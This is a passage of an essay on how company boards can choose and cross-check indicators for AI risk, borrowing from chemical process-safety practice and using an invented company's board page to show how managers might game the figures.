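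Penalties should depend more on executives' conduct, which investigators can establish from records, than on indicator readings. Sharma wants clear consequences for executives who override a safeguard without authority. A board could also take back several years of bonuses from an executive who suppresses a bad result, but not from one who reports it. Wells Fargo recovered pay from former executives only after the scandal had become public, so the rule needs to exist in advance and cover people who have left.

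The people who check the numbers should not receive bonuses that depend on those numbers. Since 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, has told banks to pay their risk and control staff independently of the businesses they oversee. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the same separation, since it favours giving hard-to-measure work to people whose pay varies less with results. At the invented company, the head of internal audit would earn the same salary whether the agent leaked 200 customers' details a month or 20.

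## Which indicators should a board receive?

A head of internal audit whose salary does not depend on the leak rate is well placed to count leaks, but the committee still has to choose its other indicators. Nobody has tested a set of AI indicators on a real board. Refineries and chemical plants have worked on a similar problem for about 20 years, partly because of the Texas City explosion, and their answers are a sensible place to start.

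### How other industries choose indicators

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out a method for companies that handle dangerous chemicals. Managers begin with what could go wrong, list the controls that should prevent it, and write down what each control should achieve. For each control, they then choose a lagging indicator, which shows when the control has failed, and leading indicators, which show whether its most important steps are happening.

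One risk is that the customer-service agent opens somebody else's account for a caller. The control is an identity check meant to prevent this. The lagging indicator is the number of wrong accounts the agent opened, including those where nobody saw anything private, because the check failed either way. A leading indicator is the share of conversations in which the agent completed the check before opening an account.

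HSE calls this pairing "dual assurance", and it is most useful when the two indicators disagree. If the agent completes every check and still opens wrong accounts, the control probably doesn't work, perhaps because thieves know the answers to the security questions. If the agent often skips the check but opens no wrong accounts, HSE suggests the company is probably measuring the wrong step. Its example is a plant that counts how many new staff finish induction training, although safety depends more on whether they can do a particular job.

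The comparison works for the agent, which makes mistakes often, but not for rare disasters, where a clean record proves little.

HSE also wants the management team, not the person who runs the activity, to set the limit for each leading indicator. A board can likewise set the limits on the figures it receives. HSE recommends a few indicators on a single sheet, because busy managers lose interest in long lists.

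The US Chemical Safety Board's (CSB) *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) reports that BP had collected some information that could have warned of process safety problems but had not used it systematically. In 2007 the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to help develop standard indicators. The API published them in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 and explained its four tiers to a panel that the CSB convened (API, 2012). The last column of this table applies the four tiers to the agent.

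| Tier | At a refinery | For the customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An escape of material with serious consequences | A leak that exposes more than 1,000 customers or puts anybody in danger |
| 2 | An escape with lesser consequences | Any other confirmed leak |
| 3 | A safety system has to act, or the plant exceeds a safe operating limit | The privacy filter stops the agent from opening the wrong account |
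| 4 | Staff finish training, inspections and repairs on schedule | Staff finish training and tests on schedule |

Only Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions, because companies can't compare themselves unless they count the same things. Tiers 3 and 4 depend on the equipment at each site, so each site chooses its own indicators. AI companies have no agreed definition of a Tier 1 event, so a board can compare its company's incident count with past counts but not with a rival's.

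API (2026) published a fourth edition in August that adjusts the cost thresholds in Tiers 1 and 2 for inflation. The change is reasonable, but an accident that counted last year may not count now, so a refinery's accident total could fall without any change in its safety.

The standard also has weaknesses that an AI version could share. The safety board noted that the drafting committee included no community leaders, regulators or environmental groups, although it accepted the result. Companies adopted the indicators quickly, and companies with 91% of US refining capacity reported their 2011 figures to the API. But when the API argued in 2012 that the standard was driving improvement, it cited webinar attendance and the number of conference talks by users. These measure activity, like the Tier 4 indicators, and do not show that refineries had fewer accidents.

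Beasley and colleagues recommend looking outside the company as well. Their example is a restaurant chain that watches petrol prices, because families eat out less when fuel is expensive. The invented company could track successful attacks on other users of the same AI model. Beasley and colleagues also advise reading several indicators together, since a single indicator seldom captures a whole risk, and checking whether each has given warning of trouble. The Institution of Chemical Engineers cautions that even leading indicators do not predict the future.

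### Current proposals for AI

Consultancies, trainers and compliance specialists have begun to publish AI metrics for boards. Their lists are suggestions rather than findings, and several of the publishers sell related services. *Board-Level Metrics for Measuring AI Accountability* (2026), from EC-Council, which certifies security staff, recommends reporting the share of AI projects with a named owner. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) lists 13 metrics, including the share of employees who finish AI training on time. Compliance Podcast Network's *Board KPIs for AI Governance* proposes six metrics, each with a trigger for raising the matter with senior people. Crowe's *What Good AI Governance Looks Like and How To Prove It* starts with the number of AI systems a company has documented.

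A company could meet most of these without reducing any risk.

| Proposed metric | How to meet it without lowering risk |
|---|---|
| Share of AI projects with a named owner | Enter one executive's name beside all 40 systems |
| Share of staff trained | Have everybody click through a 20-minute video |
| Share of systems with a signed, current risk record | Sign the records without testing anything |
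| Share of AI uses sorted by risk | Sort them all into the lowest category |
| Share of changes that followed the approved process | Approve every request, or record fewer changes |
| Share of suppliers' AI tools that passed a review | Accept the supplier's own answers to a questionnaire |
| Share of systems that pass fairness and robustness tests | Choose easy tests |
| Number of significant incidents that reached senior leaders | Call fewer incidents significant |

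Most of these metrics would belong in Tier 4 because they count paperwork and activity. The invented company could score 100% on the first seven while its agent leaked 200 customers' details a month. Managers still need such figures, since a system with no owner is a problem. But EC-Council asks for an owner who has the power to stop the project, not just a name. A director can test that by asking when an owner last stopped a project.

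Metrics that describe a share of known AI systems have a further weakness, because the company may not know about all the systems it uses. In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), 23% of 146 respondents reported an audit of where their company used AI. About 6%, or nine respondents, had set metrics for managers' reports, according to NACD's *Governance Surveys*. A company that has never looked for unregistered systems can truthfully report that all 40 of its known systems have a risk record.

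Small choices in a metric's definition can also hide long-running incidents. Compliance Podcast Network calls one of its metrics the mean time to resolve an incident but defines it as the median, the middle value. If five incidents take one, one, two, three and 180 days, the median is two days and the mean is about 37. The metric also counts time only from when the company detects the incident, so a fault that went unnoticed for a year and took a day to fix counts as one day.

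EC-Council treats a fall in reported near misses as a warning, because it often means that staff have stopped reporting. That is a sensible response to the silent hospital units. But EC-Council also regards a steady or rising number as healthy, and managers who know this can ask staff to file trivial reports. To detect gaming, it advises looking for sudden improvements with no operational evidence behind them. This check might have caught JPMorgan's halved value at risk, but not a team that loosens its definitions a little every quarter.

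Some of these ideas are worth keeping. EC-Council wants boards to see a project's "governance debt", meaning which safeguards it has postponed and for how long. PwC includes independent assessment of high-risk systems, and Compliance Podcast Network attaches a response to every metric.

### Ten indicators for the example company

The indicators below are a proposal based on these designs and on how earlier reports failed. The limits shown are illustrations, and the committee would set the actual ones.

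| Indicator | Definition | Who produces it | Limit and required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unregistered systems | AI systems that a scan finds in use but that are missing from the company's register | Internal audit, from network logs and payment records | If any handles customers' data, the company tests it within 30 days or switches it off |
| 2. Outside testing | Share of high-severity systems that somebody outside the owning team tested in the past six months | Internal audit | Below 75%, untested systems get no new powers or users |
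| 3. Planted failures caught | Share of hidden test failures that monitoring catches | Internal audit | Below 90%, managers repair the monitor and audit repeats the test within a month |
| 4. Serious incidents | Events that seriously harmed a person or business, or exposed more than 50 customers or an unknown number, each with a short account | Risk function, with internal audit checking the accounts | After every incident, managers explain the cause and the repair to the committee |
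| 5. First reported by outsiders | Share of all confirmed incidents that a customer, journalist or other outsider reported first | Internal audit | Above 25%, audit investigates what monitoring missed |
| 6. Time to the board | Days from the earliest record of a new serious incident to the day the committee's chair hears of it, for the slowest case | Company secretary | Above three days, the head of the unit explains the delay in person |
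| 7. Waivers and breaches | Every open exemption from a rule and every crossed limit, by age | Risk function | After 90 days, the committee votes to renew it or the activity stops |
| 8. Definitions changed | Every change to a measure, category or limit, with its effect on the figures | Internal audit | The committee votes on each change, and audit reports both versions for a year |
| 9. Rating gaps | Systems in a random sample of 12 that managers rate safer than an outside reviewer does | Outside reviewer | Above four, the reviewer rates all high-severity systems |
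| 10. Forecasts and outcomes | New serious incidents that managers forecast, beside the number that happened | Managers forecast and internal audit counts | If outcomes are more than double the forecast for two quarters, somebody independent takes over the forecast |

Managers can bend every one of these, so each needs a partner that would look worse, or at least odd, if they did.

| Indicator | How managers could bend it | What would reveal it |
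|---|---|---|
| 1. Unregistered systems | Warn teams before the scan, or define "AI system" narrowly | Incidents in unregistered systems (4) and changed definitions (8) |
| 2. Outside testing | Move untested systems out of the high-severity group | Changed definitions (8) |
| 3. Planted failures caught | Tune the monitor to the kinds of failure that audit plants | Outsiders report more incidents first (5) |
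| 4. Serious incidents | Split one event into several small ones, or never confirm it | Outsiders' reports (5) and the outside reviewer's ratings (9) |
| 5. First reported by outsiders | Make it harder to complain | Planted complaints that never reach the records (3) |
| 6. Time to the board | Start the clock when managers confirm the incident | The date on the first outside report (5) |
| 7. Waivers and breaches | Raise the limit, or close an old waiver and open an identical one | Changed definitions (8), with audit dating each breach from its start |
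| 8. Definitions changed | Tell staff to apply the same words less strictly | Rating gaps (9) |
| 9. Rating gaps | See the reviewer's ratings before submitting their own | Incidents in systems that both sides rated safe (4) |
| 10. Forecasts and outcomes | Call fewer events serious, or forecast far too many | Incident accounts (4), and a forecast high enough to need action itself |

Pairing two indicators doesn't help if the same trick improves both. If the company hides its complaints form, outsiders report fewer incidents and fewer incidents are confirmed in total, so indicators 4 and 5 both look better. Internal audit should therefore plant complaints as well as leaks. It can have people pose as customers and report a fault, then check whether their reports appear in the records.

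Internal audit produces or checks most of the figures, so an audit team that was weak or too friendly with management could make most of the page unreliable. The outside reviewer in indicator 9 provides some protection if the committee itself appoints that reviewer.

The scan in indicator 1 misses some systems, but registered systems can serve as the planted cases for estimating how many. If the scan finds 30 of the 40 registered systems and three unregistered ones, there are probably about four unregistered systems in total.

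The estimate assumes that unregistered systems are as easy to find as registered ones. Staff who use a free chatbot on their own phones leave no payment record and may never connect to the company's network, so the real number is probably higher.

### One page, with invented figures

The page below shows how the indicators might look in a board pack. Every figure and event is invented.

| Indicator | Last quarter | This quarter | Limit | Within limit? |
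|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unregistered systems | 5 | 3 (about 4 in all), none with customers' data | None with customers' data | Yes |
| 2. Outside testing | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | At least 75% | Yes |
| 3. Planted failures caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 46 of 50 (92%) | At least 90% | Yes |
| 4. Serious incidents | 3 new, 1 continuing | 3 new, 1 continuing | Account of each | Accounts below |
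| 5. First reported by outsiders | 5 of 25 (20%) | 9 of 24 (38%) | At most 25% | No |
| 6. Time to the board, slowest case | 9 days | 41 days | 3 days | No |
| 7. Waivers and breaches | 5 open, oldest 120 days | 7 open, oldest 211 days | 90 days without a vote | No |
| 8. Definitions changed | 0 | 1 ("high-severity") | Committee vote | Vote due |
| 9. Rating gaps | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 | At most 4 | Yes |
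| 10. New serious incidents, forecast and actual | 1 forecast, 3 happened | 1 forecast, 3 happened | At most double, two quarters running | No |

The accounts of the four serious incidents read as follows:

- *Continuing.* The customer-service agent gave out other people's details about 600 times. The repair is three months late.
- *New.* A customer who writes in Spanish told the call centre that the agent had shown her a stranger's address. Staff logged this as a general complaint. We do not know how many other customers the fault affected.
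- *New.* The mortgage system misread scanned payslips and wrongly rejected 14 applicants. A member of staff approved every rejection. A housing charity noticed the pattern.
- *New.* A drafting tool put one supplier's prices into a letter to its competitor. The employee who sent the letter reported it the same day.

A director who reads only the top of the page will see three improvements. The company has fewer unregistered systems, it has tested a larger share of its high-severity systems, and its monitor has caught more planted failures.

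But outsiders tested six high-severity systems last quarter and six this quarter. The share rose to the limit because managers took two systems out of the group, saying that a member of staff reviews their decisions. One was the mortgage system, and the third account describes a member of staff approving 14 wrong rejections. The company is still breaking its limit under the old definition, and the director should vote against the new one.

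The monitor's 92% catch rate on planted failures is also less reassuring than it looks, because outsiders were first to report nine of 24 real incidents this quarter, up from five of 25 last quarter. The increase could be luck, but it would also fit HSE's account of a control that passes its routine checks and still fails. The Spanish complaint suggests one reason internal audit's tests might miss such failures, since it may be planting them only in English conversations. The director can ask for the language of each planted failure, and for a sample of Spanish conversations before the next meeting.

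The three new incidents took one, three and 41 days to reach the chair. The median, three days, would have met the limit. The Spanish complaint took 41 days because the call centre had no category for a leak. The chair needs to hear such news by telephone, since the next pack may be weeks away. Many boards seem to lack quick channels. In a 2026 survey of more than 200 public company directors, reported in Corporate Board Member's *New Research*, fewer than half said they regularly received real-time or near-real-time operating figures between meetings.

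The oldest open breach should take up most of the meeting. The agent's attack success rate has been 3% for 211 days, above the limit of 2%. Under the company's rule, the agent should have stopped opening accounts on the first day, but the head of customer service signed a waiver. The breach was already 120 days old last quarter, and the committee should have voted on it then but did not. The directors now have to decide whether to stop the agent from opening accounts or accept the risk themselves.

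The rating gaps are within the limit, but in all four, managers rated the system safer than the reviewer did. If honest disagreements were equally likely to go either way, all four would favour managers only one time in 16. Managers also forecast two new incidents over the two quarters, and six happened. If the forecasts were right and the incidents were unconnected, six or more would happen about one time in 60. Neither result proves dishonesty, but the committee has enough reason to ask somebody else for the next forecast.

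The page contains almost no evidence about the board's limit of a 1% chance a year of exposing more than 10,000 customers. The closest is the breach in row 7, because the attack success rate is used to estimate that chance.

### A company that builds frontier models

For a frontier developer, the register in indicator 1 should list every place where a model can act without monitoring and every model version that runs inside the company, including unreleased ones, because staff may use a new model for months before any customer does. Directors hope to see no serious incidents, so a forecast of them will not tell the board much. Managers could instead forecast how the next model will score on tests of dangerous abilities. Those results arrive with every model, so the committee would soon learn whether the forecasts run low.

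The page also needs a line for each of the gravest risks, showing the model's latest score with its range, the threshold, and how strong the safeguards must be once the model reaches that threshold. One developer's policy does not pair a threshold with required safeguards. The developer scores each risk out of 64 before and after safeguards, but sets no upper limit on the second score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives that policy 6% for its control indicators and suggests that such limits would be easy to add.

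The committee should also see a page before each big training run and another before each release, in addition to the quarterly one. Campos and colleagues point out that a developer can set its risk tolerance, thresholds and likely safeguards before the final training run, and predict roughly what the model will be able to do. After training, it only has to measure the model and search for new dangers. They recommend this order to avoid delaying releases, but it also makes gaming harder, because nobody knows which threshold would be convenient when the thresholds are set.

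A separate indicator should count the routes to harm that testers found and the company's risk model lacked. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can read very long documents, and so might get dangerous knowledge from them that it never learned in training. A count of zero could mean that the risk model is good or that nobody looked hard, so the committee also needs to know how long the testers worked, what access they had, and whether any came from outside the company. Campos and colleagues want developers to commit not to interfere with outside testers' findings.

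A bank that breaches a risk limit can usually sell assets to get back under it. Campos and colleagues observe that frontier AI developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice developers can adjust only how capable the model is. The committee's page should therefore state what the company would do if safeguards fall short, such as cancel the training run, remove an ability or postpone the release. If none of these is a real option, the threshold does not limit the risk.

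### A small company

Ten indicators would be far too many for a lettings agency with 25 staff and four AI tools, all bought from suppliers. KPMG's *AI Governance Principles for Boards* (2026), written with the business school INSEAD, invites boards to apply its principles in proportion to the company's size, sector and risk. A small company can use fewer indicators partly because its managers can hide less from the board. The owner may be one of three directors and sit beside the person who answers complaints.

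The wider gap is between the company and its suppliers, who know when the tool changed and how often it fails. The agency can't plant failures in a supplier's monitoring, and EC-Council warns that suppliers' own dashboards rarely show whether the customer's business is in control. So the directors need a few things they can check themselves:

- a list of AI tools, compared once a year with the company's card statements;
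- a short account of every case in which a tool harmed a customer;
- the date of every change that a supplier made to a tool;
- the results of 20 test conversations a quarter, in which a director or friend poses as a customer.

Twenty conversations will catch only gross faults. If all 20 go well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. But the agency can repeat the same 20 after each update from the supplier, and a tool that passed 19 in March and 12 in June has clearly got worse. Two small firms could test each other's tools to get independent ratings.

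The agency can drop the forecasts and the rating gaps, since it has too few systems for either to mean much. It should keep the accounts of harm, because a tool that screens tenants can keep somebody out of a home whatever the size of the company using it.

### Do directors have the time and the expertise?

*Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025) reports that a third of the directors and executives in a Deloitte survey thought their boards spent too little time on AI. In PwC's 2026 survey, 71% of directors named AI as the board skill most in need of strengthening, and only 18% rated the quality of metrics linking AI's results, risks and business performance as good or excellent.

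Finding board time is easier than finding the resources to produce the indicators. The filled-in page and its four accounts take a few minutes to read, against an average pack of 220 pages, and the questions they raise might fill an hour. Most of the extra work falls on internal audit. HSE found that companies usually already collect the necessary data for other purposes, but warned that collecting and analysing data takes a lot of resources. A company that lacks the resources for all ten indicators should start with the register, the incident accounts, the list of waivers and the list of changed definitions, because these mostly require accurate records rather than special tests.

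It is harder to say how much expertise a board needs. To interpret the figures above, a director had to notice that six out of eight is the same six as six out of ten, and ask why a breach was 211 days old. Neither requires knowing how a language model works. Logitech's chair, Guy Gecht, says in McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks* that it isn't realistic for every director to be highly technical, but that the board needs enough fluency between them. That seems about right for a company that uses AI but doesn't develop it.

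At a frontier developer, a director without technical training can't judge whether the 50 failures planted in a test resemble the ones that matter, or whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Some developers have directors who can. Others could give the board committee its own paid adviser, who reads the test reports and answers to the committee's chair. Appointing a single technical director is a weaker solution because the other directors may defer to that person, and the board would then rely on one director's judgment instead of one manager's.

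Directors may also use AI to do the reading. Two in five told PwC they use it in their oversight work. An AI summary of the invented page might report that outside testing rose from 60% to 75% and leave out the changed definition in row 8. A director who uses a summary should still read the original page, which is short.

NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) found that directors want risk reports that look further ahead. On this page, planted failures, old waivers and forecasts do so, though none of them can predict which system will fail next. Once internal audit has compared a year or two of readings with later incidents, the committee can drop the useless indicators if it records the change in row 8.
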